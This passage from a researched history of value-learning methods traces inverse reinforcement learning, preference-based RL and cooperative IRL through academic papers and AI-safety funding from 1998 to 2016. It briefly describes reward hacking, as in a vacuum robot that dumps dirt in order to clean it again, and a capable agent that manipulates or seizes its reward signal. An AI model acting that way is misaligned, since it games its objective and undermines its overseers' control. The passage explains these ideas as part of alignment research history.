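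These gains are modest, and by a stricter standard that required at least 90% of the distance to match, the model still failed on nearly half of the trips. It also had no features for the weather or the time of day. But the drivers were people doing their ordinary work, and their choices included the inconsistency that earlier experiments had left out.

### Learning from ratings and rankings

Other researchers wanted to teach machines without having to perform the task. By the early 2000s, people had trained robot dogs and simulated dogs with rewards, as in clicker training for real dogs. Users of LambdaMOO, an online virtual world, had rewarded a software agent called Cobot for its behaviour. Cobot treated their rewards like any other reward in RL.

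In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) changed how the agent used human rewards. A TAMER agent builds a model that predicts how its trainer will rate each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not try to maximize the sum of future ratings, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when rating it.

The model they used is a weighted sum of the changes that an action makes to the situation. After each rating, the algorithm adjusts every weight by

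$$\text{step size} \times (\text{actual rating} - \text{predicted rating}) \times \text{change in the feature}.$$

In Tetris, for example, holes under the blocks are bad. Suppose a move removes two holes, and the model predicts a rating of 0.2 but the trainer gives 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes falls by 0.16, so the model now predicts higher ratings for moves that remove holes. If the trainer gives no rating, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away.

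Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The most comparable program that learned by itself needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. However, most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get any further. The best programs that learned by themselves cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

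The trainers could rate each Tetris move, but many tasks go too fast for that. In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had 19 people train an agent, which chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, to drive a weak car out of a valley. They spread each rating over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, to allow for human reaction time. For the first five attempts, these agents did better than a conventional RL program that the experimenters had tuned for good results over 20 attempts. The conventional program then caught up.

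Knox and Stone noted that trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earns praise in the first game may earn none in the third. Comparisons avoid part of this problem with ratings.

The two groups that introduced preference-based RL in 2011 presented their work at the same conference. In one of the papers, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng and colleagues described a first step towards combining preference learning with RL so that agents could learn from more kinds of feedback. Their method tries each action available in a given state and then ranks the actions.

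Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag compared whole performances in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They wanted to train swarms, large groups of small and possibly unreliable robots. An expert can't easily demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do, and may not know, since the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. Simulators were also a poor option, because they need a lot of computation for large swarms and miss the small differences between real robots. But an expert can still watch two performances and prefer one.

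The robot first sorts its sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each performance by the share of time it spent in each cluster. An algorithm then looks for weights $w$ that give every preferred performance a clearly higher score:

$$w \cdot u_{\text{better}} - w \cdot u_{\text{worse}} \ge 1 - \xi.$$

It keeps the weights small and penalizes the slack $\xi$, which lets it break a constraint when the expert's rankings conflict. Suppose there are two clusters, "near a wall" and "in the open". Robot A spends 70% of its time near a wall and 30% in the open, while robot B spends 20% near a wall and 80% in the open. If the expert prefers B, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint without slack are −1 for the wall and +1 for the open. A then scores −0.4 and B scores 0.6.

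The robot generates new policies, picks one that scores well or does something unfamiliar, and performs it for the expert. Unfamiliar behaviour needs a bonus because a cluster that no performance has reached yet has a weight of zero. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to find a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to move in step. They wanted the method to need between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

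To reduce that number, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the next performance more carefully. For example, the best performance so far might be worth 5 points under every set of weights that fits the rankings, candidate A 6 points under all of them, and candidate B 10 points under half of them and 0 under the other half. B's average is only 5, but if the expert dislikes B, the robot still has its earlier performance, so showing B is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, compared with 6 for A. APRIL approximates this calculation. It learned competent policies from a couple of dozen rankings in the car-and-valley task and in a test problem about cancer treatment. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, also by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tried this approach on a real e-puck, a small mobile robot.

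Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, used shorter pieces of behaviour in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Their program shows an expert two short trajectories and asks which is better. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the trajectory closer to it, and it updates a probability distribution over possible targets after each answer. The answers in their experiments came from a simulated expert that followed the same assumption, so the experiments did not test how the program handles a person who judges differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) later drew on both Akrour's work and Wilson's.

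### Stated purposes and funders

These researchers explained in their introductions why they wanted machines to learn from people, and most of them thanked their funders at the end.

| Work | Stated purpose | Funder |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | To use RL on tasks whose reward is hard to write by hand | US Department of the Interior and DARPA, the US defence research agency |
| Ramachandran and Amir | To learn skills from experts and to model people, animals and opponents in games | National Science Foundation and CERL, a US Army laboratory |
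| Ziebart and colleagues | To predict and recommend drivers' routes | None named |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | To train agents with fewer costly trials and let non-programmers teach them | National Science Foundation and DARPA |

None of the named funders was a charity set up to prevent an AI catastrophe. The French group did not have a safety purpose either. Its slides, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2013), introduced the work through swarm robotics and the problem of training a robot with limited resources, although the title would suit a talk on AI safety.

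Abbeel and Ng came close to a later safety argument when they wrote that people who drive competently cannot state a reward for driving well. But they saw this as a practical problem, "a significant barrier to the broader applicability" of reinforcement learning and optimal control. They reported that engineers usually adjusted the reward by hand until the machine behaved properly. This is tedious, and it works only if someone can see the bad behaviour and correct it in time, which Wiener had worried people could not do with some machines.

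Knox and Stone's 2009 paper is harder to classify. They wrote that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. If every wish to prevent harm from AI counts as a safety motive, this one does. But they gave the car as one example of how learning trials can do damage, and financial investment as another. The danger also comes from the car's inexperience and would pass once it had learned to drive. Safety writers were concerned about a machine that becomes very capable while pursuing the wrong goal, a problem that better training would not fix. If "safety motive" means only this concern, all four works fall outside the safety community.

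### Value learning in safety writing

Daniel Dewey reached a similar problem from that concern in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He started from I. J. Good's theory that a machine more intelligent than people could improve itself again and again. Dewey argued that such a machine would often work against people if its makers trained it by RL, because its goal would be to collect reward, which is not what people want for its own sake. He proposed an agent that is unsure of its utility function and learns about it from evidence. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

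$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes, and $U$ is a possible utility function.

Dewey's approach looks a lot like Bayesian IRL, since both assign probabilities to possible goals and average over them, but they differ in when they average. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink earns 10 points, the wrong one earns nothing, and asking loses 1 point. Ramachandran and Amir's rule averages the rewards before the robot acts, so either drink is worth 5 and asking has no value. Dewey's agent takes account of what it will have learned by the end of each history, so it asks first, for an expected score of 9.

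Dewey's agent needs a specification of what counts as evidence about the utility function, which Dewey left to the designer. Ramachandran and Amir had already given one for a single kind of evidence, the actions of an expert who usually chooses well. They had also built and tested an algorithm, whereas no computer could fully carry out Dewey's definition.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, took up Dewey's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass people. He thought value learning was promising but needed more research. Bostrom's job at Oxford complicates the employer test even in this period. He was one of the best-known safety writers, but going by employer alone would place him in academia along with the engineers, who worked at universities and public research institutes.

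### What the missing citations show

If the two groups worked separately, we would expect them not to cite each other. On the academic side, this holds for the demonstration papers by Abbeel and Ng, Ramachandran and Amir, and Ziebart and colleagues, and for both of Knox and Stone's papers. None of them cites any writing on catastrophe from AI, Wiener's 1960 warning, or Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper.

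That is weaker evidence than it seems. All five papers came out before Dewey's paper and *Superintelligence*, so only the lack of citations to earlier work is informative. They could have cited Bostrom's first articles on the dangers of superintelligent AI, such as *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), but these were philosophy and contained no learning methods. The preference papers of 2012 would be a slightly fairer test because they came out after Dewey's paper, but only by about a year, and there was little reason to discuss his argument in a robotics paper.

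Researchers writing short conference papers also tend to cite the methods they use or compete with. Someone who had read Wiener and been worried by him would still have had no technical result of Wiener's to cite in a paper on taxi routes. The missing citations are therefore good evidence that these methods did not borrow techniques from safety writing, but they are poor evidence of what the inventors had read or feared. The stated purposes and the funders are better evidence of that.

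The safety writers did borrow from academia, as Dewey's paper shows. His formal starting point was the work of Marcus Hutter, a university researcher who had defined an ideal RL agent, and he set out to criticise RL, itself an academic method. Dewey need not have copied Ramachandran and Amir for his approach to resemble Bayesian IRL, since both approaches started with an agent that maximises an expected total, made the goal uncertain, and applied the standard rules of probability. On the test of ideas, the safety writers depended on academia in a way that the academics did not depend on them.

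This makes the period good evidence for the academic account. By 2012 universities had methods for learning from demonstrations, ratings and comparisons, and inventing them had not required a fear of superintelligence. The motive and funding tests separate the two sources fairly well, but the employer test fails because of Bostrom. The people test works only if the comparison ends in 2014, because Abbeel, who had earlier taught a simulated car to hit other cars, co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Russell in 2016.

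## University researchers take up AI safety, 2014 to 2016

No document from 1998 or 2000 ties IRL to a fear of advanced AI, but several from 2014 to 2016 do, and university professors wrote or signed many of these. Money from safety funders arrived in the same years. The safety community may have used it to recruit academics, or academics may have become worried on their own and then found people willing to fund their work. Dates help to decide between these explanations, because a grant can't have caused a concern that came before it.

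### Russell's change of mind

In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell explained the section of his textbook about the consequences of success in AI. He said that people in the field had not been thinking much about the question, probably because success seemed too far away. He began warning the general public in 2014. In May of that year, the British newspaper the Independent published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

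In an essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, Russell argued that a machine whose values differ from people's becomes more dangerous as it gets better at making decisions, and that one more capable than people might cause human extinction. He credited this argument to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others. To people who thought the danger was centuries away, he replied that Ernest Rutherford had declared atomic energy impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell also saw a more immediate need for the research, because household robots and self-driving cars would have to share many human values. He suggested IRL as one way to give machines those values.

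Russell traces this view to a winter evening in 2014, according to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*. He was on sabbatical from Berkeley, riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI ought to support moments like that one. He thought designers should stop giving a machine an objective and stepping back, and should instead build systems that work with people to find out what people value, even as it changes.

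The story explains his approach to the problem better than it explains his worry. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists him as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge University centre concerned with threats to human survival, so he was already involved with the subject by then. TIME describes another influence, a 2013 email from Human Rights Watch, after which he campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons. But such a weapon can kill people while pursuing the objective its makers intended, so that campaign need not have led him to IRL.

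Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's students, was working on robotics when he started his doctorate at Berkeley. In a 2018 episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he said that his adviser came back from a sabbatical towards the end of Hadfield-Menell's first year and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. Hadfield-Menell was in his fifth year at the time of the interview, which puts the adviser's return at around the middle of 2014. He had three advisers and did not say which one he meant, but the date fits Russell's stay in Paris. Hadfield-Menell made value alignment his main subject about a year after the adviser's return.

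### The open letter and its research priorities

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that Tegmark had helped found the year before, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Quanta Magazine reported that Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it. It eventually collected 11,251 signatures, including those of DeepMind's founders and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

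A signature on the letter is weak evidence of a safety motive, because even someone who worried only about unreliable cars could agree with its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

The technical proposals are in an accompanying document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Russell and Tegmark drafted it with Daniel Dewey, who had proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn its utility function from evidence. Much of it concerns unemployment, weapons law, privacy and software security. IRL comes up under "validity", the question of whether a machine that meets its formal requirements also behaves well. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can comply by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

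Russell and his co-authors arrived at IRL by ruling out two other ways to give very capable systems values. The first was for designers to write the values down. Nobody can yet express even one country's law as a utility function, and a literal version would work badly because legislators expect judges to interpret what they write. The second was to train the system with rewards, but a sufficiently capable agent might manipulate the reward signal or take control of it. The remaining option was for machines to learn values while they run. They wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach" to this, citing Russell's 1998 abstract and the 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. They also mentioned preference learning, citing a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on the statistics of comparisons.

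The same passage cites *The Value Learning Problem* (2014), a report on the difficulty of aligning a machine's values with people's. Nate Soares wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit outside academia that had worried about superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone. He asked how a machine smarter than people could learn what to value from labelled examples, and how it might work out what its operators intended. For the second question he drew on IRL, and therefore on Ng and Russell's work. Before 2015, safety researchers had mostly borrowed from university researchers, not the reverse. But within months of Soares's report, Russell, who had named IRL, was citing it on why the method mattered.

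Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the document as an article under the same title, giving their affiliations as Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the employer test it is a purely academic paper, though Tegmark was president of the charity that had first published it and Dewey's institute was devoted to risks of this kind.

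### The 2015 grants

FLI's grant announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, credits the letter with bringing in the money. Elon Musk saw how many leading researchers had signed it and committed $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, says it added $1,186,000. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

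FLI counted three projects on learning what people prefer by observing their behaviour, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford. Other recipients came at human wishes and values from different directions:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Inferring what people want, allowing for the limits of human and machine reasoning |
| Owain Evans | Inferring preferences from people who plan badly, procrastinate or act on impulse |
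| Paul Christiano | Systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved |
| Kaj Sotala | Whether machines can learn concepts, including moral ones, as people do |
| Vincent Conitzer | A system that makes plausible moral judgements |
| Long Ouyang | Programs that work out what a user meant from a few examples |

Russell's summary describes a problem for any method that assumes people act optimally. Because people have not cured cancer, a machine that assumed they plan perfectly might infer that they don't care about curing it.

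A Future of Life Institute abstract, almost certainly for the same project, describes the core of the work as a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, which is the idea of the 2016 cooperative IRL paper. A grant application that gave fear of AI as the reason for IRL would have settled the question of motive for 1998, and a document very close to that exists for 2015. The project already aimed to keep powerful machines in line with human values before it produced its best-known paper.

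Ouyang's project was about program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. A system that takes requests literally might return just "a" when asked for a word that starts with "a". Ouyang wanted systems that try to infer the intention behind a request. In 2022 he was the lead author of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. About seven years earlier, a safety charity was already paying him to work on what users mean, though this does not show that the grant led to InstructGPT.

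Two of the other recipients had already worked on machine safety or reward inference. Daniel Weld, who had proposed rules against harmful side effects with Etzioni in 1994, received a grant to give planning algorithms some understanding of harm. He had been interested in the problem for 20 years before FLI existed, so FLI can't have recruited him to it. Brian Ziebart, who had inferred taxi drivers' preferences in 2008, received a grant to make predictions less overconfident in unfamiliar situations. His method involves finding the worst possible data that would still fit everything seen so far. Overconfidence matters to anyone who uses machine learning, as well as to people who fear superhuman AI.

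Projects like that are hard to classify, and Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty when it reviewed the round in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It had become more worried that some applicants nominally addressed safety while continuing work they would have done anyway. It thought nine of the projects were promising and probably would not have happened without the grants. Eight other grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and supplies much of the safety community's money. Open Philanthropy thought those recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the grants.

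These are a funder's own impressions, held with low confidence. They suggest that money made the least difference to people already in the safety community, and more to some researchers outside it.

### The founding and funding of CHAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's centre at Berkeley, opened in August 2016. It aims to turn AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems. CHAI announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016).

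Open Philanthropy's (2016) account of the grant lists seven colleagues who joined Russell. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. The planned research included IRL from sources such as text and video, goals that rest on partly defined terms such as "health" and "death", and how human inconsistency affects attempts to infer values.

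Russell already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, $340,000 from FLI and $280,000 from DARPA. Open Philanthropy's grant brought the total to about $7.7 million, 77% of it from the two safety funders, Open Philanthropy and FLI. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for between $7 million and $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. If the NSF had approved the application, his public funding could have exceeded his funding from the safety community.

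The centre probably would not have opened in 2016 without the grant. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce one without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. It said it wanted more researchers to take up AI safety and expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help make the subject a normal part of machine learning. It described Russell as more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

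That last remark suggests that the money did not create his concern, because Open Philanthropy chose him for a concern he already had. His group released the cooperative IRL paper in June 2016, two months before CHAI's founding grant, so the founding grant cannot explain the paper. The FLI grant came early enough that it could have paid for the work.

*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (Good Ventures, 2019) records another Open Philanthropy grant to the centre, of $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant for five years, and in April 2024 it revised the amount to $11,955,246. Together with the original main grant, these total $17.7 million and cover nearly all of the period from CHAI's founding to the start of 2026.

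When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it gave a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. CHAI later became an obvious example of a university safety group. In a debate under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, one commenter listed places where research on catastrophic risk might belong and chose CHAI to represent academia. He thought a university would happily take a donor's money for a chair in AI safety and let its professors carry on as before. He trusted grants for particular projects more, and gave Russell as an example of someone who might lead one.

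### Preferences of inconsistent people

The problem in Russell's cancer example also interested Owain Evans at Oxford and Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman at Stanford. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), they tried to infer people's preferences from choices those people might regret.

Ramachandran and Amir's exponential rule treats mistakes as noise, so it assumes a person is always more likely to choose the better option. But someone who gives in to temptation makes the same mistake repeatedly, so an algorithm that models mistakes only as noise will infer that the person likes the tempting option best.

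Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built the temptation into the model of the person. They used hyperbolic discounting, an idea from psychology and economics in which a reward of size $u$ that is $d$ steps away feels as if it were worth

$$\frac{u}{1 + kd},$$

where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, which is worth 10 to her and is ten minutes away. She will pass a doughnut shop, worth 6, after eight minutes. With $k = 1$, the café feels worth 10/11, or 0.91, when she leaves home, and the doughnut 6/9, or 0.67, so she plans to go to the café. At the shop door the doughnut feels worth its full 6, while the café, still two minutes away, feels worth 10/3, or 3.3. She buys the doughnut.

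Under the constant discount factor $\gamma$ that Ng and Russell used, this reversal can't happen, because as she walks, the discounted values of both rewards grow by the same proportion. An observer using their model has to conclude that she prefers doughnuts. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting also considers the possibility that she prefers the café but gave in to temptation. If she takes a longer route the next day to avoid the shop, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

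The algorithm assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience, then updates them after each choice. It can also allow for false beliefs, such as not knowing that a restaurant has closed. In an experiment, people who were shown the same choices also explained some of them by such systematic errors.

This worsens the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, because each choice now has more possible explanations. Someone who chooses a doughnut once might like doughnuts, be impatient or not know about the café. The observer needs either more varied evidence or strong assumptions about how people go wrong.

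The paper also shows how the motive test can mislead. Its abstract begins with practical questions, such as which posts to show a user and which jobs a person would find rewarding. In the grant summary for the Future of Life Institute, Evans proposed to study whether the same approach could let an AI learn the whole of human values. Both purposes may have been sincere, but someone who read only the abstract would probably classify the research as ordinary machine learning, and someone who read only the grant summary would classify it as safety work.

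### Recruited, or already worried

*The role of academia in AI Safety* traces the field to some rationalists, members of an online community devoted to better reasoning, who realised that people might build powerful general AI and would need to control it. It also says that the early community preferred independent groups such as MIRI because it thought academia wasn't ready. If so, the community seems to have succeeded in recruiting the professors who arrived around 2015.

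There is evidence of an effort to recruit researchers. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, spoke to Russell in February 2014, and Open Philanthropy talked with him several times about supporting his work before the CHAI grant. Both FLI and Open Philanthropy wanted more researchers to enter the field, and a student who joined CHAI in 2017 could reasonably be called a recruit.

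This account fits the older academics less well. Russell was advising the Cambridge centre by the time of the GiveWell call, and FLI's money followed a letter he had drafted. Selman had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, about five years before FLI existed, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* quotes the panel's finding that members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but wanted more research on preventing unexpected behaviour.

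These academics did not work everything out alone. Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument he made on Edge, and Omohundro had presented his ideas at the Singularity Summit in 2007, well outside the usual academic conferences. Russell had asked the general question in the 1990s and was worried before anyone paid him, but safety writers supplied much of the detailed reasoning about why a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. He then connected that reasoning to a method of his own.

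Safety advocates also influenced public funders. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell urged the agency to include wording similar to FLI's in its next call for proposals. A researcher who won a grant under that call would have received public money for a topic that a safety charity had helped to add to it.

Several people fit neither account. Hadfield-Menell took up the subject because of his supervisor, rather than independently or through recruitment by an outside group. Dewey worked at a university institute founded by Bostrom, drafted the research priorities with two professors, helped FLI run its grant competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. He was an academic, a safety researcher and a funder within about two years. Soares did his work at MIRI, so he was never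 an academic recruit.

The authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) are even harder to sort. The paper describes five practical problems, including harmful side effects and reward hacking, and gives these affiliations:

| Author | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané | Google Brain |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University |
| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley |
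| John Schulman | OpenAI |

Half of them worked for Google rather than a university or a safety organisation. Amodei had also been a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and had sat on the panel that chose FLI's grants in 2015. Of the 11 proposals he supported in the first round, 10 reached the second and four received money. Steinhardt, then a graduate student, had taken part in GiveWell's call with Russell. By 2017 he had received an FLI grant for a summer school and was advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety.

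## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016

Russell's FLI grant was for a cooperative form of IRL, which his group released in June 2016. Hadfield-Menell wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with his three advisers, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. They gave the danger of misaligned machines as a reason for the research, but most of their tools came from universities.

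### Two faults in plain IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in a simple plan for giving a machine human values, which is to have it watch people, infer their reward function and adopt that function as its own. One is that a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that she wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot a single permanent goal, to maximise the person's reward. The robot gets better at this as it learns what her reward is.

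Standard IRL's other fault is its assumption that the person acts as if the robot were not there. The robot therefore sees only what she happens to need that morning. A person who wants a useful robot would also show it where she keeps the spare coffee and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or try making a cup under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because it treats the robot as a passive observer.

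Hadfield-Menell made a more general complaint in his 2018 interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The standard mathematics of AI takes the reward function as given, which he thought had led the field to overlook the importance of getting it right. He and Russell wanted a theory in which the machine did not know the true objective and had to learn it from a person.

### The game

CIRL is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Its parts are:

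- $\mathcal{S}$, the possible states of the world.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability that the two players' actions in state $s$ lead to state $s'$.
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, describes what this human wants, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward that both players receive.
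- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter, which both players know.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a value of $\theta$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The robot doesn't see the reward, so it has to learn about $\theta$ from the human's behaviour.

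The human teaches and the robot learns because both receive more reward when the robot knows more about $\theta$, although the definition of CIRL requires neither behavior. The definition is broad enough that "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) could present its method as an instance of CIRL.

Games in which players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. The best general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start.

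Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker, following a 2013 method by Nayyar and colleagues. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who does not know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "go left if you want coffee and right if you want tea". The human applies the rule to her own $\theta$. The coordinator then sees the human's action and updates the probability of each possible $\theta$.

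The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so the number of hidden states is only

$$|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|.$$

The best action in a POMDP depends only on the current probabilities of the hidden states, according to an old theorem. A robot in a CIRL game can therefore act optimally without remembering the game's history, as long as it keeps its current belief about $\theta$ and can see the state of the world.

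The problem can still be huge, because the coordinator must choose a rule that gives the human an action for each possible reward. With four actions and three possible rewards, there are $4^3 = 64$ rules. With 20 possible rewards, there are about a trillion. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the first approach that worked at scale was AssistanceZero in 2025, nine years after the CIRL paper. It helped players in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

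The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their rules before the human learns $\theta$. Designers can program only the robot to follow such an agreement, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players would arrive at a good pair of rules.

### Paperclips and staples

To show that expert demonstrations can be poor lessons, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

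After the human's turn, the robot gets no more information, so its best choice is to act as if $\theta$ equaled its average under the robot's belief. This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. An expert acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot knows that such an expert makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it estimates $\theta$ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples. These are worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to the human, while fifty of each would have been worth 50.

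She does better by making one of each, if the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally. She gives up 0.02 now, but the robot then earns 50 instead of 45.9.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

She should switch from two staples to one of each at the point where the two totals are equal:

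$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \theta = \frac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

Setting $92\theta = 51$ gives the upper limit, $51/92$, or about 0.554. Between these limits she makes one of each, whereas the expert does so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The robot's replies are still optimal under the new rule. If it sees one of each, its average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.5, so making 50 of each is worth 50, while making 90 of either kind is worth 45.

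This proves that demonstrating like an expert is not always the best response to a robot that runs IRL. In this example, however, teaching makes little difference. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the expert and the robot together earn 69, while the teacher and the robot earn about 69.3.

### The navigation experiment

Teaching helped much more in a simulated navigation task. The human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot moved on its own for the second half. The reward at each point was a weighted sum of features, each measuring how close the robot was to a particular place. The robot knew the places but not the weights, and it estimated them with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method.

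A program played the human in two ways. As an expert, it collected as much reward as it could. As a teacher, it chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ lists the path's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ lists the totals that the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to communicate better.

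In one case with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of demonstration on each, with either 3 or 10 features. They mainly measured regret, the reward the robot lost because it had to estimate the weights.

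| Measure | Demonstration | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Regret | Instructive | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| Squared error in the weights | Expert | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Squared error in the weights | Instructive | 1.0 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations cut regret by 98% with 3 features and 73% with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the gap as especially large with 10 features, but it was only slightly larger in absolute terms (11.8, compared with 11.1 with 3 features) and smaller as a proportion. With 10 features, the robot acted much better even though its estimate of the weights hardly improved. It seems to have learned what it needed for the task without learning the person's reward accurately, which could be a problem if the task later changed.

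The simulated teacher also knew exactly how the robot learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected experienced users to start teaching this way, but the experiment had no human participants, so it shows what a very well-informed teacher could achieve.

### The five tests applied to the paper

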